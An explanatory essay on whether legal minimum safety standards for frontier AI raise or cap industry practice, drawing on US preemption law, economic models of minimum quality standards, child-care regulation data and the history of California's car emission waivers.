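# Do minimum AI safety rules raise industry practice or cap it?

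## What minimum standards, ceilings and preemption are

A minimum standard is a legal rule that sets the least a firm must do, such as how clean a new car's exhaust must be or how carefully a company must guard its customers' data. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, came under such rules only recently. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all rely on safety frameworks, documents in which developers describe how they assess and reduce severe risks. Under the EU Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to a regulator, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the two American laws as requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier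 AI bill in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

People disagree about how such laws affect the companies they cover. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 because it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company worried that, without a legal duty, competing laboratories would have a growing reason to cut back their safety and disclosure work. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the law requires no particular level of safety. A company could write that it does next to nothing about these risks, and it can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. ARI still calls the law a good first step for California,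 whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can return to the subject. Congress moves more slowly, and ARI fears that it could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up with an evolving technology".

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect risk management. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from older regulation of cars, factories and personal data, where similar disputes have gone on for decades.

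### Floors, ceilings and preemption

A floor is a legal minimum that other governments and firms remain free to exceed. A ceiling is a legal standard that also forbids lower-level governments to demand more. Suppose Congress requires every new wood stove to capture at least 80 percent of its soot. The drafters could finish the rule in either of two ways:

- Floor: "Nothing in this Act prevents a State from requiring a higher percentage."
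- Ceiling: "No State may require a percentage different from the one in this Act."

A state that wants to require 90 percent can do so under the floor wording but not under the ceiling. A 70 percent stove would break federal law under either wording, even in a state content with that standard. A manufacturer may sell stoves that capture 95 percent in both cases. The word "ceiling" is therefore a little misleading, because it limits what governments may demand and leaves firms free to do more. Campaigners already use these terms for AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained to the Washington Examiner that a draft House bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

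Preemption occurs when federal law, which the US Constitution makes supreme, displaces state or local law. Floor preemption displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal standard, while ceiling preemption also displaces stricter ones. In *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, Glicksman and Levy (2007) point out that floor preemption comes with almost any federal environmental standard, since no state can excuse a firm from a federal duty by setting a weaker standard. They think ceiling preemption needs more justification, because a stricter state rule doesn't hinder enforcement of the federal one and seems to further the same goal.

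The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains the three kinds of preemption that American courts recognise: express, field and conflict. Express preemption rests on a clause in the statute, and its reach depends heavily on the wording. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "relating to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court read that phrase broadly enough to displace state consumer-protection rules against deceptive fare advertisements. Field preemption applies without such a clause, where federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that courts infer Congress left the states no room, as with nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption applies where a firm cannot obey both federal and state law, or where the state law obstructs Congress's aims.

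Congress may intend a federal rule to be a ceiling even if the statute never says so. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a car safety statute did not expressly displace injury suits under state law, but that the suits failed anyway because they conflicted with the federal scheme. So readers cannot always tell from the preemption clause alone whether a federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Congress can reduce the doubt with a savings clause, which preserves some category of state law. Courts sometimes also start from a presumption against preemption, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it stopped applying the presumption to express preemption clauses.

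European lawyers make a similar distinction between minimum and maximum harmonisation. Harmonisation is the EU's adoption of common rules for its member states. Minimum harmonisation lets a member state keep or adopt stricter rules of its own, while maximum harmonisation does not. Krämer and Onida note in *Stricter Standards* that legal writers invented both terms and that European Community law did not use them. The Community treaty permitted stricter national measures in certain fields, including consumer protection and social policy. In other fields, Community legislation in principle ruled them out unless its own provisions implied otherwise.

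The EU's NIS2 Directive sets minimum standards for cybersecurity. Its Article 5, which RGPD's *Article 5 Minimum harmonisation* reproduces, lets member states adopt provisions "ensuring a higher level of cybersecurity" as long as these fit their other obligations under EU law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, by contrast, sets a ceiling. Counsel's *ECJ Judgment on Maximum Harmonization Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2009) reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that member states may not adopt more restrictive measures, even to give consumers more protection.

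### Why a ceiling is more than an upside-down floor

Floors are meant to guard against too little regulation and ceilings against too much, but Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that they differ in more than direction. He starts from the likelihood that the federal regulator will make mistakes, since legislatures and agencies are slow, know less than the firms they oversee, work from old information and sometimes fall under the industry's influence. If Congress sets a floor too low, a state can set a stricter rule, and a court hearing an injury suit can bring out evidence by means an agency lacks. What they learn then gives the federal regulator reasons to reconsider.

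A ceiling removes those other decision-makers as well as their decisions, so Buzbee prefers to call it a "unitary federal choice". He warns that placing all the power in one institution "can freeze regulatory developments". In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar/Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Two*, the legal scholar Thomas McGarity gave the example of the federal flammability standard for clothing, which was by then more than fifty years old and which a piece of newspaper could meet. McGarity argued that if a standard like that also blocks lawsuits, manufacturers have little incentive to improve their products as safer technologies appear.

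This argument rests more on reasoning about institutions than on measurement, and Buzbee had few cases to test it on in 2007 because federal ceilings had been rare. It is also weaker when Congress sets a floor too high, since no state can lower the floor and only Congress can correct it. However, the firms that pay for an excessive rule usually have the money and motive to lobby against it, more so than the people whom a lax rule leaves exposed. Buzbee (2008), in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*, accepts that ceilings are sometimes appropriate.

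### The case for ceilings

Much of the case for uniform rules is about cost. Verchick and Mendelson (2009), in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism*, find floors "very appealing" but grant that layers of regulation are expensive to understand and obey. The problem is worst for design requirements, because if each state specified a different air bag, car makers would have to retool their assembly lines state by state. A single regulator also saves public money, because only one government has to develop the standard. Buzbee, in the discussion published by the Center for Progressive Reform, accepts preemption where physical mandates clash or where divergent rules destroy economies of scale, though he considers such cases rare. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, argues for uniform AI rules on the grounds that experience with other digital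 technologies has shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

How much of this applies to AI depends on the rule. A car cannot satisfy two states that require incompatible air bags. But if one state requires incident reports within ten days and another within five, a company that reports within five days satisfies both, and its extra cost is mostly paperwork.

One argument for preemption is that it can stop states from imposing the external costs of their regulation on others, a view found in the 2013 law review article *Preemption and Textualism*. When a large state sets a strict rule, manufacturers may redesign their products for the whole country, and people elsewhere then pay for a policy they had no vote on.

 

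In his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom referred to shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Supporters see this as leadership, while advocates of ceilings see it as one state making national policy.

Harm that crosses state lines can also justify a floor. Verchick and Mendelson imagine a factory that dumps waste in a rural Illinois river and makes the water undrinkable for a Missouri town downstream. Illinois gets the jobs and tax revenue, so it has little reason to consider the harm to Missouri. Scholars disagree about whether states also compete with each other to loosen their standards. Richard Revesz has argued that state regulators will tend to choose the standards that maximise their citizens' overall welfare, while Kirsten Engel answers that politicians want voters to see them doing everything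 possible to attract business. Glicksman and Levy argue that courts should identify the specific problem distorting states' incentives and displace state authority only as far as that problem justifies.

### How one government's rules reach other places

The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" in work that began with *Trading Up* (1995). Companies that want to sell in California must meet its standards, and because one production line is cheaper than two, they often build everything to the stricter standard. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the EU's influence on the rest of the world. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, distinguished de facto spread, in which firms apply one jurisdiction's rules where those rules do not bind them, from de jure spread, in which other governments copy the rules into their own law. De facto spread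 tends to come first. Exporters who have already paid to comply then lobby their home governments to impose the same standard on rivals who do not export.

Bradford gives five conditions for a jurisdiction to set rules for others through its market alone:

1. A large market. Firms adjust when access is worth more than the cost of adjusting. EU rules on recyclable car parts changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, because they sold many cars in Europe, and hardly touched American ones, who sold almost none there.
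2. Regulatory capacity, which means the expertise and resources to enforce rules and the authority to punish firms that break them.
3. A preference for strict rules. The United States led on consumer and environmental standards until the 1980s, when the EU began to overtake it.
4. Inelastic targets, meaning targets that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas a tax on financial transactions might simply send the trading elsewhere.
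5. Non-divisibility. The firm cannot keep separate standards for separate markets, or would lose money by doing so.

The evidence for the effect is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found a pattern consistent with it among developing countries that export cars and components to places with stricter emission standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of American states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The two results are compatible if the effect requires a product that crosses borders, such as a car, rather than equipment that stays in place, such as a factory's smokestack filter. The essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* likewise report movement toward stricter standards but continued differences between countries.

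Bradford says that the Brussels effect is mainly one jurisdiction overriding others, and that an upward race often fails to follow. The effect can raise firms to the leading jurisdiction's level, but it gives them no particular reason to go beyond it. A federal ceiling prevents any state from becoming the leading jurisdiction.

### What can rise and what can freeze

"Raising" and "freezing" can describe the law, the typical firm's practice or the leading firm's practice, and these don't always change together. In the wood stove example, suppose that four manufacturers' stoves capture 60 percent of the soot and a fifth's capture 95 percent. Congress then sets a minimum of 80 percent. The four improve to 80, but the leader drops to 80 because customers now regard every legal stove as clean enough. The average across the five manufacturers rises from 67 to 80 percent, while the best stove on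 the market falls from 95 to 80.

In an upward ratchet, each standard becomes the base for a stricter one, and governments seldom return to a weaker one. A cap in practice arises when firms or legislatures settle at the legal minimum although the law lets them exceed it. This can happen even when the minimum standard does not preempt stricter laws.

Much of the argument over SB 53 mixes these levels. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said the bill would require documents that most of the covered companies already shared, though inconsistently. A press release from the California State Senate office of the bill's author presented it as a way to codify voluntary commitments and level the playing field. Both concern the typical firm and the laggard. Anthropic's fear that laboratories will scale back their programmes is about firms that already do more than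 required, and ARI's fear of a locked-in federal standard is about the law, so all four claims could be true.

Four questions help to establish which outcome a given minimum produced, or is likely to produce:

1. Where did the law set the minimum relative to existing practice? A minimum that every firm already meets changes little at first, though it may stop a later decline.
2. Did the law leave anyone free to go further? The answer can differ for states, courts and firms.
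3. How did lawmakers update the rule? Some statutes give an agency the power to tighten a standard, and others need a fresh vote of the legislature each time.
4. What did firms above the minimum then do? They may keep up their over-compliance, meaning performance better than the law requires, or drift down to the minimum. They may also hold back, limiting or hiding good results for fear that a regulator will turn them into the next minimum, and that behaviour is hard to observe from outside.

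## What economic theory predicts for firms already above the minimum

A firm that already exceeds a new legal minimum does not have to change anything to comply, but its weaker competitors have to improve, which changes the market it sells in. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models an industry in which firms choose their products' quality and then compete on price. In that model, high-quality firms respond to a minimum by raising their own quality further. Other economists have since changed Ronnen's assumptions, and in several of their models the high-quality firm lowers its quality instead.

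### A worked example

Suppose two firms, a leader and a laggard, sell the same kind of product at different qualities. Buyers differ in their taste for quality, $\theta$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A product of quality $s$ at price $p$ is worth $\theta s - p$ to a buyer with taste $\theta$. Developing quality $s$ costs $s^2/2$, so each improvement costs more than the last, and making copies is free. The firms choose qualities first, then prices. *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs* (Liao, 2008) gives the equations for this case.

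Let $s_H$ and $p_H$ be the leader's quality and price, and $s_L$ and $p_L$ the laggard's. Buyers with a taste above $(p_H - p_L)/(s_H - s_L)$ choose the leader's product. Those below that point but above $p_L/s_L$ choose the laggard's, and the rest buy nothing. Once each firm has found its best price against the other, the leader's profit is

$$\frac{4 s_H^2 (s_H - s_L)}{(4 s_H - s_L)^2} - \frac{s_H^2}{2}$$

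The first fraction is revenue, and the factor $s_H - s_L$ in it explains why the firms choose different qualities. If their products were equally good, each would undercut the other until neither earned anything. Without regulation, the leader chooses a quality of about 0.253 and the laggard about 0.048.

A legal minimum of 0.06 forces the laggard up by about a quarter. The leader now has a closer competitor and moves up to get away from it, but only to about 0.255. The table also shows two stricter minimums.

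| Legal minimum | Leader's quality | Laggard's quality | Leader's price | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 0.0244 | 0.0015 |
| 0.06 | 0.255 | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.0225 | 0.0014 |
| 0.096 | 0.264 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.0160 | about 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | leaves the market | 0.125 | 0.0313 | – |

The leader raises its quality so little because that choice depends mostly on its own customers. With no competitor, it would sell to half the buyers at a price of $s/2$, earn $s/4$, and stop improving at a quality of 0.25, where a further improvement costs as much as it brings in. Competition from the unregulated laggard adds only 0.003, and the minimum of 0.06 adds another 0.002. Even the strictest minimum that the laggard can survive, about twice its original quality, raises the leader's quality only to 0.264.

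Above that level, the laggard shuts down, and the leader drops back to 0.25 and earns more than before. In this model, a leading firm loses from a mild minimum but gains from one strict enough to drive out its competitor.

### Other kinds of competition and cost

In some industries, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild minimum then always lowers total welfare, meaning buyers' gains plus firms' profits. This doesn't imply that the leader cuts its quality. If the two firms in the example choose quantities instead of prices, they start at quality levels of about 0.252 and 0.090. These are closer together than under price competition because firms compete less intensely on quantity, as Motta (1993), in *Endogenous Quality Choice*, also found. A minimum a quarter above the laggard's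 level still raises the leader's quality slightly, to 0.253. But the leader then sells to 43.7 percent of buyers instead of 45.1 percent, and total welfare falls from 0.0624 to 0.0615. With price competition and a minimum of 0.06, total welfare rises from 0.0692 to 0.0706.

In Ronnen's model, quality is a development expense, like a safety test that costs the same however many people use the product. Crampes and Hollander (1995) assumed instead that quality adds to the cost of every unit, as a catalytic converter does. The leader still raised its quality, according to the summary by Hotz and Xiao (2005) in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*.

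The number of firms may matter more. Pezzino, an economist at the University of Manchester, found that a minimum raises average quality when three firms compete on quantity, and contrasted this with earlier findings for price competition among more than two firms. Results for two firms may therefore not apply to an industry with several leading companies.

### Models in which the leader slips

In Ronnen's model, buyers care only about quality and price. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* adds a preference for one brand over the other, and the leader then responds to a binding minimum by lowering its quality. Average quality can also fall. Brand loyalty softens price competition, so the leader has less need to differ from the laggard in quality. The improved laggard also takes some of the leader's customers, which leaves the leader fewer sales to pay for quality. *Are "innocuous" Minimum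 Quality Standards really innocuous?* (Garella, 2004) gives equations for such a market. If the brand loyalty parameter equals 1, the leader lowers its quality by an eighth of a unit for every unit the laggard has to add.

Garella's main result concerns a minimum that every firm already meets. Suppose the leader can pay for research that makes quality cheaper. Without a minimum, the laggard would respond to a stronger leader by lowering its own quality, which makes the research more profitable. A minimum at the laggard's current level prevents this response, so the leader does less research even though no firm has had to improve. Garella presents this as a counterexample, not a general rule, but it still matters for laws like SB 53, which mostly require what large developers were already doing. McCannon (2018), in *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation*, likewise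 found that a minimum can lower the expected quality of the better product when innovation is uncertain.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled an AI industry in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They found that a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. In a simple version of their game, revenue equals the product's final safety level, the two companies split it evenly, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a law, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5.

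Suppose the law now requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.45, below the product's current 0.5. The developer can contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must still reach 0.45 and will make a small profit by doing so. The developer saves its entire safety cost and loses only a little revenue, while the product's safety falls to 0.45. Adding a minimum of 0.25 for the developer would restore safety to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues found that well-chosen minimums for both companies can raise safety above the unregulated level and benefit both companies.

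### Why firms might settle at the minimum

The leader's loss in the worked example also gives it a motive to withhold good results. If publishing one would lead a regulator to impose the minimum of 0.06, the leader would give up as much as 8 percent of its profit to keep it secret. John Maxwell made the general argument in a 1998 paper on minimum standards as a barrier to innovation.

A leading firm can also influence the rule openly. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found that a minimum standard normally leads both firms to improve quality but lowers their combined profits, so the industry has reason to want a weak standard. In the later version, *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (2000), they showed that a high-quality firm can get a weak standard by committing to a quality level before the regulator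 acts. This lowers welfare, so they doubt the social benefits of corporate self-regulation. AI developers that published safety frameworks before legislatures wrote their laws may have had a similar influence, whether or not they intended it.

Firms make some voluntary efforts to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, a strategy that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett analysed in 2000. Once a law passes, firms lose that reason to exceed it. How much they then cut back depends on whether they expect further regulation. If an agency can tighten the standard every few years, firms may keep up their effort to avoid a stricter one, but they also have a reason to hide what they can do. If nobody expects the law to change, firms have neither motive.

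A minimum may also weaken the reward for a good reputation. Kranton's *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality* (2003) considers products whose quality buyers cannot see before they pay. Firms keep quality high only if the price includes a premium worth protecting, and competition for customers can remove that premium. A legal minimum could remove it too, if buyers settle for any legal product, as in the wood stove example. A certificate for firms well above the minimum might preserve the premium. American child care has such a certificate.

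### Evidence from child care

American states set minimum standards for staffing and training in child-care centres, which makes the industry a good place to test these models. *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations* (Chipty and Witte, 1997) used firm-level data from a nationally representative sample of markets and found that minimums made firms more likely to leave certain markets. Average and maximum quality could both fall where excessive standards drove out high-quality firms. If no firms left, both could rise, and the best firms may have improved to stay ahead, as Ronnen predicted.

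Hotz and Xiao had more data, about 150,000 records of individual centres from the 1987, 1992 and 1997 censuses of service industries, which they matched to state rules. They relied on changes within states over time, after allowing for nationwide trends. A simple comparison between states could mislead, because states where parents care more about quality may also adopt stricter rules. They measured quality by accreditation from the National Association for the Education of Young Children, whose requirements are well above any state's minimum. The accredited share of centres in the average local market grew from 0.8 percent in 1987 to 9.4 percent in 1997.

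The average state rule allowed about 4.4 infants per staff member. Lowering that limit by one infant reduced the number of centres in a typical postcode area by 9 to 11 percent. The study's estimates also imply that the share of centres with accreditation rose by about 4 percentage points. Because accreditation standards are far above the legal minimum, Hotz and Xiao consider this consistent with Ronnen's prediction about high-quality firms.

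Closures of unaccredited centres could explain part of the rise, because they increase the accredited share of those that remain. Hotz and Xiao's *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry* reported that stricter ratios also deterred new centres from opening. But if a tenth of the centres disappeared and none of them had accreditation, the 1997 share would rise only from 9.4 to about 10.4 percent, leaving most of the 4-point rise unexplained.

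A simpler explanation than Ronnen's is that a centre forced to hire more staff has already paid for part of what accreditation requires, so meeting the remaining requirements becomes worthwhile. The minimum would then be improving ordinary centres rather than moving the leaders further ahead. Hotz and Xiao could not separate these explanations. Their estimate for infants also depends on the nine states that changed the staffing rule during the study period.

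By contrast, each additional year of schooling that a state required of centre directors lowered the accredited share by about 1.7 percentage points. States regulate the inputs to child care rather than its quality, so a centre that must spend more on one input can spend less on another. Frontier AI laws that require documents and procedures leave room for the same substitution. Some children also seem to have moved to family day-care homes, which face lighter rules. The gains in accreditation went mainly to richer areas.

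### Hidden quality and harm to others

Buyers in Ronnen's model know exactly how good each product is, whereas Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) assumes that only sellers know. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't recognise, so better sellers leave and quality deteriorates. Leland found that a minimum raises welfare in a number of such cases, and that a profession left to set its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality tends to cause this deterioration but found that a minimum may or may not be worth having. Neither result gives a firm a reason to exceed the minimum, because its customers still couldn't tell if it did.

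A leading company has less reason to exceed the minimum when the harm falls on third parties, even if buyers are well informed. In the worked example, the leader offers more safety than the laggard because some people will pay for the difference. If a kind of safety protects only strangers, buyers may pay nothing for it. A company that earns its money from other features would then provide none without a law and exactly the minimum with one, so the minimum would raise safety but also be a cap in practice. Ronnen argued that the case for minimum standards is stronger when better products also benefit people other than the buyer, and gave safety products as the example.

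A company that pays for access to a frontier AI model can see whether it writes good code, but has little means of checking whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, and would bear only a small part of the harm if it did. A developer that does more than the law requires to reduce that kind of risk must therefore have motives that the theory leaves out, such as fear of lawsuits or the convictions of its founders and staff.

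## California's car emission standards, 1966 to 2026

California's car emission standards are one of the longest-running examples of a government going beyond a national minimum. California limited exhaust emissions from 1966 models, two years before the first federal limits took effect, and for decades afterwards federal law allowed only California to set stricter standards. Much of the harm from exhaust falls on people other than the car's buyer, so carmakers had little commercial reason to reduce it on their own.

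### California acts first

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, traced the smog over Los Angeles largely to car exhaust. In 1964 California set the country's first limits on hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide in car exhaust. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) lists an uncontrolled car's emissions as 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 90 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The new limits were about half that, at 4.3 and 44 grams.

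Carmakers had told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. But under state law the requirement took effect once officials had certified two workable devices, and in June 1964 they certified four, all from outside suppliers. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. If the accusation was right, the whole industry held back successfully until outside suppliers showed the regulator what was possible.

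Congress authorised national standards in 1965. James Quigley, a federal health official, told senators that separate state rules were the last thing a carmaker should want, because "you would go out of your mind" trying to design for all of them. The federal government then adopted California's approach for 1968 models. By 1967 several more states were preparing standards, and the manufacturers asked Congress for a single national standard.

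Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985), in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, tried to explain why Congress passed federal car emission laws when environmentalists had little organised power in Washington. They argued that the car industry had come to fear inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws more than federal regulation, so a federal statute became attractive if it displaced the state laws. Buzbee, in *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword*, cites their article among several in support of what he calls a broad consensus that state action turns industry opponents into supporters of federal law. On this account, pressure from the states produces both the national minimum and the demand for a ceiling, because the industry wants preemption in return for supporting federal law.

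### One exception, and a right to copy it

In 1967, Congress gave the auto industry most of what it wanted by barring states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles", a ban that is now section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act. Congress first meant to apply the ban to all fifty states, but California's delegation won an exception. The statute offers a waiver to any state that had adopted its own standards before March 30, 1966, without naming California, the only state that qualified. Senator George Murphy told colleagues that California would be a "testing agent" for the country.

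To use the exception, California adopts a standard and applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The EPA holds a hearing and must grant the request unless it finds one of three defects:

- California was arbitrary in judging its standards, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
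- Carmakers could not comply in the time available at a reasonable cost.

Opponents of a waiver carry the burden of proof. Congress added the words "in the aggregate" to the first test in 1977 because tighter control of one pollutant can make another harder to control. California's limits for 1982 models, for example, allowed twice as much carbon monoxide as the federal limits but less than half as much nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog.

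In the same year Congress added section 177, which lets other states adopt California's standards. Many of them could not meet federal air-quality targets and wanted cleaner cars. The U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* requires an adopting state's standard to be identical to one for which California has a waiver, and requires both states to adopt it at least two years before the model year begins. A 1990 amendment forbids states to force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", one that matches neither the federal nor the California design. A federal appeals court observed in 1996 that manufacturers, who had wanted one standard and feared 51, now had to cope with two.

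This arrangement caps state standards but makes an exception for California. It keeps most of the savings from uniform rules while letting one government test whether a stricter standard is workable. However, California needs the EPA's approval. The National Research Council found that by 2006 the EPA had approved most of California's requests, though often very late, and had fully or partially denied a few in the early 1970s. For example, California asked in 1990 for permission to require new on-board diagnostic systems starting with the 1994 models, and the EPA agreed in October 1996.

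### How the limits moved

The table gives the limits, in grams per mile, for new passenger cars in selected model years. The figures come from the National Research Council's chronology. The two governments tested and averaged cars somewhat differently, so small differences between their limits mean little.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons: federal | Hydrocarbons: California | Carbon monoxide: federal | Carbon monoxide: California | Nitrogen oxides: federal | Nitrogen oxides: California |
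|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | – | 4.3 | – | 44 | – | – |
| 1970 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 34 | 23 | – | – |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 15 | 9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1977 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 15 | 9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1982 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1994 | 0.41 | 0.25* | 3.4 | 1.7–3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 2000 | 0.41 | 0.073* | 3.4 | 1.7–3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 2001 | 0.075* | 0.07* | 1.7–3.4 | 1.7–3.4 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.4 |

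\* Average across a manufacturer's sales, excluding methane.

Once a limit took effect, it never became looser from one model year to the next in the full chronology, which runs to 2003. Limits planned for future years were less secure. In 1970 Congress went further than California by ordering cuts of 90 percent for the 1975 and 1976 models, but the deadlines slipped. California's hydrocarbon limit reached 0.41 grams in 1977, but the federal limit did not fall to that level, a tenth of what it was in 1970, until 1980.

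The federal government did not always follow when California set a stricter limit. California cut its nitrogen oxide limit to 0.4 grams for 1982 models, and the federal limit stayed at 1.0 until 1994. For twelve years the same companies built cars to two standards, although one production line is supposed to be cheaper than two, so California's market alone was evidently not enough to make them sell the stricter car nationwide.

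### The low-emission vehicle goes national

In 1990 California changed its method by adopting a low-emission vehicle programme. Carmakers could certify each model at one of several emission levels, as long as average hydrocarbon emissions across their sales fell every year, from 0.25 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. The programme also required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of the largest carmakers' sales in 1998, rising to 10 percent in 2003.

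New York and Massachusetts soon used section 177 to copy the programme. As a rough measure of the market at stake, California had 12 percent of the US population in the 1990 census, and those two states had another 10 percent. Carmakers objected in court that different fuel and colder weather in the Northeast would force them to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California and federal versions, which the law barred states from requiring. The courts and the EPA rejected this argument because they considered altering cars for a colder state a marketing choice.

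In 1994 a commission of northeastern states, from northern Virginia to Maine, asked the EPA to require new cars sold in the region to meet California's emission standards. Together with California, these states held about 35 percent of the US population. The EPA agreed, but a federal court struck down its decision in 1997.

Congress had barred the EPA from requiring tighter national limits before the 2004 models, so the carmakers offered to meet tighter limits voluntarily. Under the National Low Emission Vehicle programme, which the EPA completed in 1998, they would meet an average of 0.075 grams in the Northeast from 1999 and in the rest of the country from 2001. In return, participating northeastern states would not apply California's programme for several years. New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont declined and kept California's programme. In 2004 the EPA began phasing in mandatory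 national standards that were similarly strict or stricter.

As in 1967, the carmakers accepted a higher national standard in exchange for fewer state ones. They also avoided the zero-emission requirement in the states that took the deal. The requirement proved too ambitious in California itself, and in 1996 the state dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. The National Research Council still credits the requirement with starting General Motors' electric vehicle programme and with early work that later helped hybrid cars.

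### Greenhouse gases follow the same route

California's legislature ordered limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2002, when no federal limit existed. The state's Air Resources Board adopted them in 2004. The limit for cars and the lightest trucks was an average of 323 grams of carbon dioxide or its equivalent per mile for 2009 models, falling to 205 grams for 2016 models. Heavier pickups and sport utility vehicles had a separate, looser limit.

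Thirteen other states moved to adopt the rules, and the group made up about 40 percent of the American car market. Carmakers sued, arguing that a carbon dioxide limit was in effect a fuel economy rule, which federal law bars states from setting. Trial courts in Vermont and California rejected that argument in 2007. But that December the EPA announced that it would refuse the waiver, arguing that climate change was not unique to California.

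In 2009 the Obama administration granted the waiver and negotiated a national programme. The carmakers dropped their lawsuits, and California agreed to treat a car that met the new federal limits as meeting its own. Under the federal rules, 2016 cars and light trucks combined were expected to average 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. A second round, completed in 2012, aimed at 163 grams by 2025.

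*Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (Carlson, 2009) uses the term "iterative federalism" for arrangements like this one, in which federal law picks a state, or a group of states, as a second regulator, and the two levels of government then repeatedly respond to each other's rules. Carlson credits many of the most important state climate policies to these exchanges rather than to states acting alone. Unlike an ordinary floor, the waiver system limits the number of competing standards. It also gives the chosen state a reason to build a large expert agency, because the state's rules may eventually apply nationwide.

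National adoption mattered especially for greenhouse gases. Federal fuel economy rules apply to a carmaker's national average, so a company that sells more efficient cars in California can sell less efficient ones in Texas and still comply. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) simulated this effect and found that it would cancel well over half of the reductions from California's rule and other states' copies of it. A state that is free to exceed a federal minimum can therefore achieve little by doing so if companies may offset the extra effort there by doing less elsewhere.

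### The agreement of 2019

The first Trump administration set out to weaken the national limits and remove California's power to keep its own. In July 2019, with both moves pending, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached a deal with California to cut their cars' greenhouse gas emissions nationwide by 3.7 percent a year from 2022 to 2026. Volvo joined later. In September the EPA revoked California's waiver for greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles, and in 2020 it lowered the federal requirement to about 1.5 percent a year. The companies had promised a total cut of 17 percent over five years, before credits for advanced technology, compared with 7 percent under the federal rule.

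Under the 2019 deal, large carmakers agreed to exceed the federal minimum. But the deal was milder than the limits it replaced, which had required cuts of almost 5 percent a year, and California promised to accept it in place of its own rules. The companies also wanted protection in case a court or a later president restored California's waiver. The deal gave them a settlement in advance and let them plan their models without guessing who would win.

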